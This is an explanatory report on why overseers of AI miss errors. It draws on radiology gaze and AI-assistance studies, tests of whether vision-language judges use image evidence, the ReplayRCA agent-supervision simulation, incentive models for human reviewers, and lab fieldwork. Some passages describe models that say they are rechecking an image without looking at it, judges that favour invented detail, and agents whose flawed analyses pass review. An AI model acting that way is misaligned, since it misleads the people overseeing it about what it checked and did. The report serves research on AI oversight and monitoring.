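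Participants wore eye-tracking glasses, which might have shown who looked at the faulty line. The paper instead reports general measures, such as how many times per minute the eyes came to rest, and these didn't reliably distinguish fixed defects from missed ones.

### Sorting missed tumors by gaze

Radiology researchers have long used gaze to separate what was in view from what someone looked at. In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody tracked the eyes of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can be cancerous. They sorted the missed nodules by how long the clinician had looked at them. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (2019), they counted a nodule as looked at if the gaze rested within 2.8 degrees of it, slightly more than the width of a thumb at arm's length.

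| Type of error | Time spent looking at the nodule | Share of misses | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | None | 30% | Evidence |
| Recognition | Less than 0.6 seconds | 25% | Evidence or reading |
| Decision | More than 0.6 seconds | 45% | Reading or action |

About 30% of these misses were evidence failures by the stricter standard of where the reviewers looked. None would be if we went by what was on the screen, because the whole X-ray was in view.

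A recognition error is supposed to mean that the clinician looked at the nodule but didn't pick it out from the background. This falls on the border between the first two stages, because light from the nodule reached the eye but the clinician may never have noticed a spot to interpret.

The term "decision error" can also mislead. Long looks suggest that something about the spot held the clinician's attention. But gaze time can't distinguish between a clinician who then judged the spot harmless, which is a reading failure, and one who thought it somewhat suspicious but not worth reporting, which is a matter of the action rule.

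### What a look can prove

Researchers question both the distance and the time in the rule. People can see things they aren't looking at directly, and how far this extends depends on the target and its surroundings. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, describe an experiment in which people saw a chest X-ray for 0.3 seconds, about as long as one pause of the eye. Detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the center of gaze. Some supposed search errors may therefore involve nodules that the clinician partly saw. Wu and Wolfe advise caution about claims that someone examined a certain share of an image, but they are more confident in comparisons, such as a finding that people covered more of it under one condition than another.

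The time limit is harder to defend. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (2021) points out that a single cutoff may misclassify errors because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others. A faint nodule might take more than a second to recognize, and an obvious one only a fraction of that. The experiment in *Examining the effects of passive and active strategies on behavior* also casts doubt on the limit. People who actively directed their search failed more often than passive searchers to recognize targets they had looked at. They also seem to have looked at those missed targets for longer, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), so short looks may not fully explain such failures.

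In the best-known example, which Wu and Wolfe describe, researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a set of lung scans. Of 24 radiologists searching the scans for nodules, 20 missed it. Those 20 spent almost six seconds on the slices that contained the gorilla, and their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average. Wu and Wolfe classify most of these misses as recognition errors. The radiologists were looking for something small, white and round, so their expectations affected what they noticed even where they were looking.

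People's own accounts of where they looked can't replace eye tracking. In another experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people looked at a scene for three seconds and then marked where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. A reviewer who says "I checked that part" may be sincere but wrong.

The proportions from 1978 also don't hold for every kind of image. Doctors now often scroll through scans that show the body in three dimensions. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports fairly few decision errors in one study of lung scans. In a virtual flight through the colon, most errors were failures of recognition and almost none were of search. Three-dimensional images seem to make an abnormality easier to identify once someone has found it.

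Reviews differ on whether people now miss more abnormalities because they never look at them. Wu and Wolfe suspect so, since larger sets of images pressure readers to move quickly. But *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance in lung cancer detection*, which covers X-rays and lung scans, finds that readers had nearly always looked at the nodules they missed, and concludes that incomplete search didn't cause the misses.

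Gaze studies also support the loop objection. As radiologists gain experience, they look at less of the image because they learn where abnormalities tend to be. In one study of lung scans, radiologists searched only 26% of the lung tissue on average, but that part contained 75% of the nodules. Wu and Wolfe compare this to looking for a pepper grinder in your own kitchen, where you don't check the floor and would miss the grinder only on the rare occasion when it was there. An expert may therefore skip a region because of a sensible belief about where to look, and forcing them to examine everything would waste time.

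Knowing where someone looked can be useful. Kundel and two colleagues showed radiologists the places where they had looked for a long time without reporting anything, and this feedback helped them. It only gave them a reason to reconsider parts of the image they had already seen, so it probably helped at the reading or action stage. In other settings, showing people where they had looked didn't help much.

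### Controlling the evidence and asking for beliefs

Gaze tracking records where people looked but not what they concluded. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) instead controlled what 227 professional radiologists could see and asked them what they believed.

The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, and the experimenters randomly varied whether an X-ray came with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results, and the AI hadn't used any of it. For each possible condition, the radiologist moved a slider to give the probability that the patient had it, then said whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

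The experiment separates the stages. The experimenters set the evidence, the slider records the belief, and the recommendation records the action. Some radiologists also read the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how each radiologist's belief changed. In one version, they read the same patient in sessions at least two weeks apart, to reduce the effect of memory. In another, they read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

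Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy against the assessments of five experienced chest radiologists, who each reviewed every patient. They counted a condition as present if the average probability the radiologists gave it was above 50%. This measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong, but many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors run the tests that do exist mainly on patients they already suspect of having the condition. The main results held under several other ways of setting the standard.

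On the two broad conditions in the main analysis, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The extra evidence had these average effects:

- Clinical history improved accuracy. The average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the expert standard fell by 4%.
- The AI's predictions did not significantly improve accuracy, even though radiologists moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's.

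The second result combines two opposite effects. The AI helped radiologists when it was confident that a condition was absent, but they did worse with it than without it when its prediction was uncertain. More evidence can't hurt an ideal reasoner on average, so these failures must come after the evidence stage.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own view. In the code example, a failed test multiplied the odds of a defect by 18, which was its strength as evidence. Their model applies the same rule to the AI's prediction but adds two weights:

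odds with AI = (odds without AI)^*d* × (strength of the AI's prediction)^*b*

An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and judges the strength of the prediction in light of what they have already seen. The last condition matters because the AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, and if both respond to the same faint shadow, the AI's prediction adds little new information.

The best-fitting version of the model had *d* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.26, so radiologists gave the AI's prediction much less weight than their own view. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, as if the AI had examined a different image.

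Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, the radiologist puts the chance at 25%, and the AI predicts 30%. If the AI's probabilities are accurate on average, a prediction of 30% is about 3.9 times as likely for a patient with the condition as for one without it. A radiologist who gave the prediction full weight as independent evidence would go from 25% to 56%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist goes to 35%, which is higher than either original estimate. But if the AI's prediction was based only on the shadow that the radiologist had already considered, the estimate should stay at 25%.

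The two errors partly cancel out in this example, because giving the AI little weight limits the damage from counting the shadow twice. Making radiologists trust the AI more would remove that protection. Agarwal and colleagues also show that giving the AI too little weight couldn't by itself explain the harm. If that were the radiologists' only mistake, they would adjust their assessments in the right direction but not far enough, and the AI would never make their decisions worse.

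They tested this explanation by identifying the cases in which a person who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction. Radiologists did worse with the AI in these cases, which made up 22.5% of the total. The AI improved their estimates in the quarter of cases where ignoring the overlap should have been harmless. This is fairly good evidence for double counting, but the researchers hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance, and they had to infer what each radiologist had seen in the X-ray from the probabilities the radiologist reported.

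These findings place the problem at the reading stage but don't fully identify its cause. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether radiologists reason badly about probabilities or reason well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works. They had told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray and shown them 50 examples of its predictions.

The experiment also controls which evidence radiologists can see, but not how closely they look at it. A radiologist who overlooked part of the X-ray, or barely glanced at the AI's prediction, would appear to have given it the wrong weight. Adding eye tracking to this design would help to distinguish inattention from misweighting.

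### From a probability to a recommendation

Because the radiologists also gave recommendations, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the radiologists' action rules. The typical radiologist acted as if a false alarm was half as bad as a missed condition. By the formula for Reviewer C's threshold, such a radiologist should recommend treatment or follow-up whenever the probability of the condition is above one third.

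The radiologist in the example crosses that line when moving from 25% to 35%, so switches to recommending follow-up. Only the belief changes, while the action rule stays the same. A researcher who recorded only the recommendation might have thought the AI made the radiologist more cautious. Benk and Miller's word-list study left the same ambiguity. Asking participants for probabilities as well could have resolved it.

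The AI affected the radiologists' wrong recommendations in much the same way as it affected their stated probabilities, which suggests that most of the problem arose before the action stage. The estimated action rule may not apply in a hospital, though, because the cases were historical and no patient would suffer from a missed condition or an unnecessary test. Recommendations also didn't follow exactly from the stated probabilities, and the model treats the remaining variation as random.

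Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction, and few to a radiologist who does. But they calculate that an ideal reasoner would benefit from seeing the prediction in many more cases, so training radiologists to account for the overlap between the AI's information and their own could change the conclusion.

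### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Many studies don't ask for a probability on every case. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows what can be learned from people's choices alone, provided we know what each person would have answered without the AI. Its method measures how often people follow the AI when their own answer differs from the AI's, then divides their losses into two parts: reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases.

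Suppose a person and an AI disagree on ten yes-or-no questions. The AI is right on six and the person on four. The person follows the AI seven times, on five of the questions where it is right and two where it is wrong.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| *R*₀: always follow the AI, the better of the two | 6 |
| *B*: what the person actually did | 7 |
| *Rᵐ*: follow the AI seven times, on the best-chosen questions | 9 |
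| *R*: choose perfectly on every question | 10 |

The most that anyone could gain by choosing between the two is *R* − *R*₀, or four answers. The losses are shares of that gain:

reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) / (*R* − *R*₀) = 1/4

discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀) = 2/4

This person follows the AI slightly too often, and correcting that could add at most one correct answer. Following it just as often but choosing better when to do so would add two.

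Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed the law school questions from Bansal's experiment. Most of people's loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on. They also followed it more often than they should have, which Bansal's team had suspected was why explanations failed to help, but this accounted for very little of the loss. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have achieved little, and people needed help telling its good answers from its bad ones.

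The size of that discrimination loss is uncertain. Calculating *R* requires knowing how well an ideal reasoner could have chosen with the information available. In the main analysis, Guo and colleagues used the answers that turned out to be right, which gives the ideal reasoner the benefit of hindsight and probably exaggerates how much people missed. They report that a more conservative calculation supports the same conclusions.

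The method can also show that a study left people little room to improve on the AI. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was much better at it than they were. Even an ideal reasoner would have gained almost nothing by sometimes overruling it. People who learned how accurate the AI was did better than people who saw a heatmap of the words it had used. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but knowing the AI's accuracy seemed to help people choose when to follow it.

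Neither reliance loss nor discrimination loss corresponds to a single stage, and the same is true of sensitivity and the criterion in signal detection theory. Reliance loss may come from a false belief about the AI's accuracy or from fear of being blamed for overruling it. Discrimination loss may come from missing the relevant evidence or misreading it. Guo and colleagues add that people can misjudge either the AI's chance of being right or their own.

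They also reanalyzed an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton that recorded both beliefs and choices. Participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be arrested again and gave a yes-or-no prediction. Their probability estimates were better with the AI's help than without it, but their yes-or-no predictions were about equally good either way. Some of the benefit may have been lost between belief and choice. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because lowering an estimate from 30% to 20% can make it more accurate without changing the answer from "no".

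Some participants in that experiment made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, much as in one of Buçinca's designs. They had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the AI's prediction from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought them closer to following the AI as often as they should, without helping them tell when it was wrong.

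## Tests of whether a model acting as judge uses the evidence it is given

A model acting as judge looks like the easiest overseer to put through the substitution test. A radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice may remember it, but a model keeps no memory between runs unless someone gives it a record of them. Researchers can therefore give it the same case a thousand times and change only one detail of the input.

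The first step of that test can simply be to supply a missing image. In *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark in which judges compare the outputs of computer vision methods, restoring a withheld reference image raised the scores of four of the five larger judges by 4.9 to 9.8 points. But a judge may not use an image that is in its input, which is harder to test.

### Changing the image but not the text

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tested nine judges that assess written reasoning about an image. In their illustration, the reasoning claims that the tallest bar in a chart is blue, and it isn't. The judge assesses this text three times:

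1. With the original chart, it should reject the claim.
2. With a chart edited so that the tallest bar really is blue, it should accept the claim.
3. With a re-encoded copy of the original, in which nothing relevant has changed, it should reject the claim again.

The grounding score is

share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after the re-encoding

A judge that ignores the image scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 1. The subtraction removes verdict changes that come from general instability. On average, the judges changed 41% of their verdicts after an edit and 3.8% after a re-encoding, so few changes came from instability.

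However, a low score is ambiguous, because the verdict stays the same whether the judge never uses the image or uses it but misses this particular edit.

A second probe helps tell these apart. The judge sees the original image and scores two versions of the reasoning, one correct and one with a false visual claim. The detection rate is how often it scores the correct version higher. If the two versions are equally plausible as text, a judge that can't see the image will score the correct one higher at most half the time. A detection rate clearly above half therefore shows the judge is using the image.

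### How many edits did the judge miss?

Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the two probes together also give the rate of missed edits:

missed-edit rate = (detection rate − grounding score) − rate of change after the re-encoding

This requires three main assumptions:

- The false claim is about a single visual attribute, such as the color of a bar. The image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of that attribute matches the claim.
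- The correct and false versions are equally plausible as text, and the judge scores them by the same standard.
- A judge that misreads the original image never happens to misread it as the false value in the text.

Under the first two assumptions, the judge can tell the versions apart only when it reads the original image correctly, so the detection rate equals the share of original images it reads correctly. Under the third assumption, the judge always starts by rejecting the false claim. Its verdict then changes only if it reads the edited image correctly, so the share of verdicts that change equals the share of edited images it reads correctly. The missed-edit rate is the difference between these two shares.

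Gemini-3.5-Flash, the newest judge in the main experiment, had an average detection rate of 0.87 and an average grounding score of 0.70. It changed about 3% of its verdicts after the re-encoding, so its missed-edit rate is (0.87 − 0.70) − 0.03 = 0.14. In 100 typical cases, it would read 87 original images correctly but only 73 edited ones. The difference of 14 is a net figure, so if the judge also read two edited images correctly after misreading the originals, it would have missed 16 edits.

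The third assumption can't hold for yes-or-no attributes, because any misreading of the original gives the false value. Two of the four datasets have only such attributes, so the average of 0.14 is partly based on cases where the formula doesn't strictly apply. On ChartQA, a set of chart questions where the formula can apply, Gemini-3.5-Flash had a missed-edit rate of 0.11.

### False alarms about judges

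An auditor who sees a low grounding score may discard a usable judge. Khanbayov and Kurban looked for such false alarms among their 36 combinations of judge and dataset. In six, the grounding score was below 0.20 but the detection rate was above 50%.

Four of the six are borderline, with detection rates between 0.51 and 0.58 on at most 104 cases. The other two are much clearer. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a grounding score of 0.19 but detected 71% of the false claims. On 22 questions asking for the capital of a US state highlighted on a map, Llama-3.2-Vision had a detection rate of 1.00 and a grounding score of 0.00.

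Taken literally, the formula implies that Llama read every original map correctly and none of the edited ones, which would be strange because the edit only highlights a different state. An appendix to the paper gives a better explanation. The judge produces a score, and a cutoff converts it into a verdict. Llama's average score shifted by 1.7 points out of 10 after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the cutoff. The detection probe compares two scores directly, so the cutoff didn't affect it in the same way.

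This is still a false alarm, because the judge was using the image. But the formula counted all 22 edits as missed, even though much of the problem arose in turning the judge's score into a verdict. That is closer to Reviewer C's problem than to Reviewer A's, except that the researchers chose the threshold.

The map questions also show that the second assumption can easily fail. In an early version, models that saw only the text detected nearly every false claim, because the false capital was usually missing from the list of possible answers. After the researchers fixed this, text-only detection rates ranged from 0.36 to 0.64, well below Llama's perfect detection rate.

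### Unseen or outweighed

Even a correct missed-edit rate doesn't show why the judge missed the edits. Khanbayov and Kurban define the judge's reading as the value it uses in its verdict, and the formula is designed to cover two kinds of error. The judge may never have perceived the blue bar, or it may have perceived the bar but given more weight to something else, such as what it expected to see. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is not Enough*, call the first a perceptual failure and the second a process failure. The first belongs to the evidence stage, if having evidence means noticing it, and the second to the reading stage. The rate therefore can't separate seeing from interpreting in the model, much as gaze time couldn't for clinicians.

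Khanbayov and Kurban varied the size of the edits to bar charts for four judges. If the judges had missed edits because the edits were too small to see, they should have caught larger ones more often. Three judges showed no sign of this improvement, and the fourth's results barely changed with edit size. This counts against the simplest perceptual explanation but doesn't establish another one.

Research on models that answer questions about images, rather than judge other models' work, gives some support to both explanations. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten models pictures such as a blue banana, which a model might call yellow. Simple classifiers could recover the color in the picture from the models' early internal activity almost equally well whether or not the model's answer matched the picture. This suggests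 that the expected color outweighed the visible one. But the information researchers can extract may not be in a form the rest of the model can use.

Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, tested models without access to their internals. They asked the models to count things in images that contradict common expectations, such as an animal with an extra leg, and separately to draw a box around each thing. For Qwen3-VL-8B, both the answer and the boxes were wrong on 69% of the questions. On another 27%, the boxes were right but the answer was wrong. When the boxes differed between an edited image and its original, the model's answer changed only 11% of the time. Showing the model its own boxes before asking the question raised this to 61%.

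A correct box shows what a model can see when asked to look, but it doesn't prove that the model saw the same thing while answering the original question. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how large this difference can be. They let a model reason about one image, replaced it with a similar image that had a different answer, and added a sentence such as "let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning. The largest model they tested normally answered 88.8% of questions about the new images correctly, but only 34.1% in this test. When the user told it to check again instead, accuracy rose to 85.4%.

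The model could clearly interpret the new image. Shi and colleagues found that the model's attention to the image rose much more after the user's instruction than after its own remark. This looks more like a reviewer who claims to have checked something without looking than one who looks and misjudges it.

### Asking judges what they see

In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) had each judge compare a correct response with a version that misdescribed the image but kept its reasoning plausible. If the judge failed to prefer the correct response, they checked whether it could answer a direct question about the image.

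| Judge | Wrong verdict, wrong about the image | Wrong verdict, right about the image | All wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4% | 14.1% | 23.5% |
| Flex-Judge after further training | 6.7% | 7.6% | 14.3% |

For the first two judges, more than half of the errors came in cases where the judge could answer the direct question. The further training taught Flex-Judge to rank correct responses above ones with visual errors, and it reduced both kinds of failure. The split is approximate because an error also lands in the second column if the judge guesses the direct answer correctly, or if the question makes it look at something it had ignored.

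Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found a similar gap between what judges could see and which answers they preferred. One question called for a park's name, which didn't appear in the picture. When asked directly, the model answered that the name wasn't visible, but as a judge it preferred an answer with an invented name. Judges generally favored the more informative answer, even when it was wrong.

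This error may occur at the action stage. Common judging instructions list helpfulness, depth and detail as criteria alongside accuracy. A judge could identify the name as invented and still accept the answer for its detail. More or better evidence about the picture wouldn't change that verdict, but an instruction to reject any answer with a false claim might.

Zou and colleagues instead had the judge use the image to correct the candidate answers, then compare the originals with the corrected version. This improved performance by up to 9.8%. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many judges improved when their verdicts took into account a separate check of the visual claims. Such checks might make a judge look more carefully, interpret the image better or give accuracy more weight, so the gains don't show which stage was failing.

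Zou and colleagues also found that removing the image lowered judges' accuracy by less than five points. This is partly because people had preferred the more informative answer in 68% of one benchmark's cases, so a judge could do well there without seeing the image. When the researchers balanced the cases, accuracy fell from more than 65% to about 55%.

Removing an image is a poor test of whether a judge uses the image's content. The four proprietary judges that Khanbayov and Kurban tested changed 77% of their verdicts when a blank image replaced the original, but 57% when an unrelated image did. The verdicts seem to have depended partly on whether there was a picture at all.

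### Which errors judges catch

Errors in the work under review can also be classed as perceptual or reasoning errors. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) tests whether judges notice visual misreadings and logical fallacies in reasoning that reaches the right answer. A judge might miss a visual misreading because it can't see the image well or because it checks only the logic.

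Khanbayov and Kurban also planted visual and logical errors. In reasoning about charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 21% of the visual errors and 82% of the logical ones. On the map questions, it detected 95% of the visual errors and 14% of the logical ones. A judge's record on one task is weak evidence that it will catch the same kind of error on another.

### When the evidence is plain text

When the evidence is plain text, there is little doubt that the judge perceived it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked judges to grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced the reference with a false one. The judges should then have marked an answer correct if it matched the false reference. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%.

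The drop almost disappeared when the new reference matched what the judge already believed. The judges could therefore read a reference and follow the instructions, but they often relied on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference. GPT-5 was far less affected, and its score fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% on the same questions.

The verdicts alone don't show whether this failure happened at the reading stage or the action stage. A judge might misread the comparison because of what it believes, or it might understand the comparison but refuse to approve a false answer. Outside this experiment, such a refusal could be good oversight, because real reference answers are sometimes wrong.

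### Newer judges and small samples

Eight of the nine judges Khanbayov and Kurban tested were already a model generation old at publication. The exception, Gemini-3.5-Flash, had the highest average grounding score, which suggests that newer judges may miss fewer edits. The samples are small, with 100 and 104 cases in the two main datasets and 16 and 22 in the others. Before testing a tenth judge, Khanbayov and Kurban predicted in writing that its grounding score would not exceed its detection rate, and the prediction held on all four datasets.

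More capable judges can still be hard to diagnose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, showed judges pictures of an agent moving through a simple grid world and asked whether it had completed its task. GPT-5.4 gave the same verdicts whether the pictures came separately or combined into one image, but this consistency did not make it reliable, because it rejected 94% of the successful runs in both formats. Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 70% of the successful runs and, in 67% of matched pairs, accepted the successful run and rejected the failed one. The percentages suggest there were only about 18 successful runs, so small differences mean little.

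A judge that nearly always answers "fail" will have a grounding score close to zero whatever pictures it is given. Its verdicts alone can't show whether it failed to interpret the pictures or applied an extremely strict threshold. Asking it for a probability, as Agarwal and colleagues asked their radiologists, would help distinguish the two.

It is also unclear how well these scores predict a judge's performance on other tasks. Khanbayov and Kurban had eight judges choose the best of several pieces of reasoning about each chart. Depending on the judge, the chosen reasoning contained a visual error between 11% and 71% of the time, and neither the grounding score nor the detection rate reliably predicted which judges would do worst.

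## When overseers step in: simulations, fieldwork and incident reports

Most debate and critique experiments reveal little about the action stage, because the judge only gives a verdict and can't pause or repair the work. Researchers assume that the judge believes the answer they pick, and the data couldn't show it if they didn't. The exceptions so far have been four programmers' reviews in which the programmer recognized a defect but didn't fix it, and radiologists' treatment choices for patients from past cases. Simulations, fieldwork and incident reports come closer to showing what happens when an overseer has to step in.

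### Stopping an agent before it acts

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a test that measures whether stepping in helped. An AI agent, the worker, does back-office jobs for a simulated online shop, such as paying customers the right compensation for late deliveries. It can read orders and documents, and it can also take actions it can't undo, like issuing a refund or sending an email.

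Another model oversees the worker in one of two ways. As a live supervisor, it sees the run so far and each irreversible action just before it happens. It can let the action through or replace it, but it can replace only one action per run, and it isn't told whether the run will fail. In what the researchers call an autopsy, the model sees the whole run, is told that it failed, and picks one step to replace.

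To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restore the simulation to its exact state before the chosen step. The same worker then continues five times from the new action and five times from its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates. The second set of runs controls for the fact that a worker sometimes succeeds just because it gets another try.

In one failed run, the worker sent a customer an inadequate email. Seven of the 13 models that did autopsies rewrote the email so that the worker succeeded in all five continuations. With the original email, it succeeded in one of five, so these models scored 80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier. The worker succeeded in three of five continuations with the original refund and in none of five with the changed one, so Gemini 3.8 Flash scored −60.

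Four models worked both ways on the same 62 failing runs:

| Model | Gain from autopsy (points) | Gain from live intervention (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol's drop is statistically significant (p = 0.002). The model was among the best at diagnosing failures but the worst of five live supervisors at preventing them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, did much better live, with a gain of 43.5 points.

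GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only 3 of 25 runs that were going to succeed. It differed from the other supervisors in when it intervened and what it did. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the worker read something, such as an order or a document, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. It also tended to act early, and in 40% of the runs it acted before the step it named in its own autopsy. Making the worker read something leaves the later decision to the worker, which can still make the same mistake, and by then the supervisor has used its only intervention.

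This is partly an action failure, but a live supervisor also has less evidence than a model doing an autopsy. It hasn't seen the rest of the run and may step in before the decisive mistake has happened. The limit on where it could act probably doesn't explain the gap, since 90% of GPT-6.1 Sol's valid autopsies chose a step where a live supervisor could have acted. But the supervisors never gave a probability that the run would fail, so we can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol was sure of trouble early or just had a low threshold for acting.

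A low threshold for intervening would have made sense here. Canale and Soulis deducted 5 points per intervention, while GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions gained about 31 points on failing runs and neither helped nor hurt the others. If we ignore the value of waiting for a better moment, intervening raises the expected score whenever the chance of failure exceeds 5/31, or about 16%. In this test, 71% of the runs were heading for failure, so deciding whether to intervene was fairly easy. It would be harder in a workplace where few runs fail and interruptions are very disruptive.

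The autopsies also suggest that a worker's failure is easiest for an overseer to repair when the worker hasn't looked at something. In 33 of the failed runs, some of the information was in images, such as photographs of handwritten forms. In 17 of these runs, the worker had never opened an image, and autopsies raised its success rate by 50 points on average. When the worker had looked at the images and still failed, autopsies raised the rate by only 28 points. Two of the models that did autopsies can't process images, but they did at least as well as the average on these runs. An overseer can therefore fix an evidence failure by telling the worker to look, even when the overseer doesn't have the evidence itself.

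### Why people stop checking an AI that is nearly always right

The supervisors in that test examined every irreversible action because the software showed it to them. People need a reason to keep looking. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a model by the school's Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI improves and errors become rarer.

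A simplified version shows why. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort and always catches an error. The employer can't see how hard the reviewer is trying, so it pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be correct. If the AI errs with probability *p*, an unchecked output is still correct with probability 1 − *p*, so checking raises the chance of a bonus only by *p*. The reviewer will check only if

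*p* × bonus ≥ $1

The bonus must be at least $10 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $100 if it is wrong 1% of the time, and $1,000 if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The employer pays the bonus for every output, because a reviewer who always checks always earns it.

Suppose an undetected error costs the employer $500. At an error rate of 1%, each check saves $5 on average and takes $1 worth of effort, so it is worth doing. But the employer would have to pay $100 to get it done, and would rather accept the occasional error.

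The reviewer and the employer may agree completely about how often the AI errs and what counts as an error. They differ in what they gain from catching one, so their incentives differ rather than their beliefs. Giving this reviewer more logs would achieve nothing, although a decision not to check can look like an evidence problem, as in the maze experiments.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and reviewers care only about their average pay, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate rules may slow this growth, but under any rule based only on observed accuracy, the pay needed grows without limit as errors become rarer.

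These results assume that pay can't be negative, which rules out fines. In the example, a $100 fine for each missed error would motivate the reviewer as well as a $100 bonus does, and a reviewer who always checked would never pay it. But few people would take a job on those terms, especially if even careful checks sometimes missed an error.

Yin and colleagues instead propose planting errors. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the reviewer earns $20 for catching each one, checking an output earns $1 on average, however rarely the AI itself errs. Planted errors can therefore motivate reviewers as well as measure how good they are. The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from natural ones.

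Some experiments fit this account. In an online fact-checking task reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) attributes much over-reliance to badly designed incentives. But it also found that bonuses tailored to the situation could make people rely on the AI less even when the AI was clearly better.

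Wharton lists some less obvious choices a rational employer might make. It could delay adopting a better AI, drop human oversight and accept the failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. An AI with predictable weaknesses would also help, because people could check only the outputs likely to be wrong. The simple model leaves out professional pride and fear of blame, which may keep some people checking for longer than their pay would justify.

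### What overseers do at work

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) followed a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They argue that effective oversight depends on four conditions. The last column of the table is this report's interpretation of how those conditions map onto the three stages.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | Closest stage |
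|---|---|---|
| Observation | A view of the agent's steps as well as its output | Evidence |
| Knowledge | A realistic idea of how the agent works and fails | Reading |
| Control | Ways to limit and direct the agent | Action |
| Timely intervention | A chance to pause, redirect or undo before the damage grows | Action |

Passi and Singh found that companies that build agents often focus on intervention, for example by adding a pause button, and neglect the knowledge and observation people need to decide when to press it.

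In one task, an agent had to compare fruit flies' speeds with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent the group. By luck, that fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and anyone who saw only the number would have approved it, however well they understood the science. The researchers noticed the error only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

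A person reviewing the agent's work could also miss a numbering error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment in a fly's movement. The person can see the graph, so missing the error is a failure of reading, at least until someone shows them the numbering in the files.

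Knowledge also affects what an overseer observes, since someone who knows about the numbering problem will know to open those files. The same loop complicated the studies of programmers and radiologists. Because the laboratory mostly reviewed runs after they had finished, these cases are better evidence about noticing errors than about stepping in. They also don't measure how much each condition matters.

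Interviews with software developers give a better idea of when people intervene. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) spoke to 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched it work. Much of their oversight therefore happened before there was any output to judge, so it doesn't fit well into the three stages.

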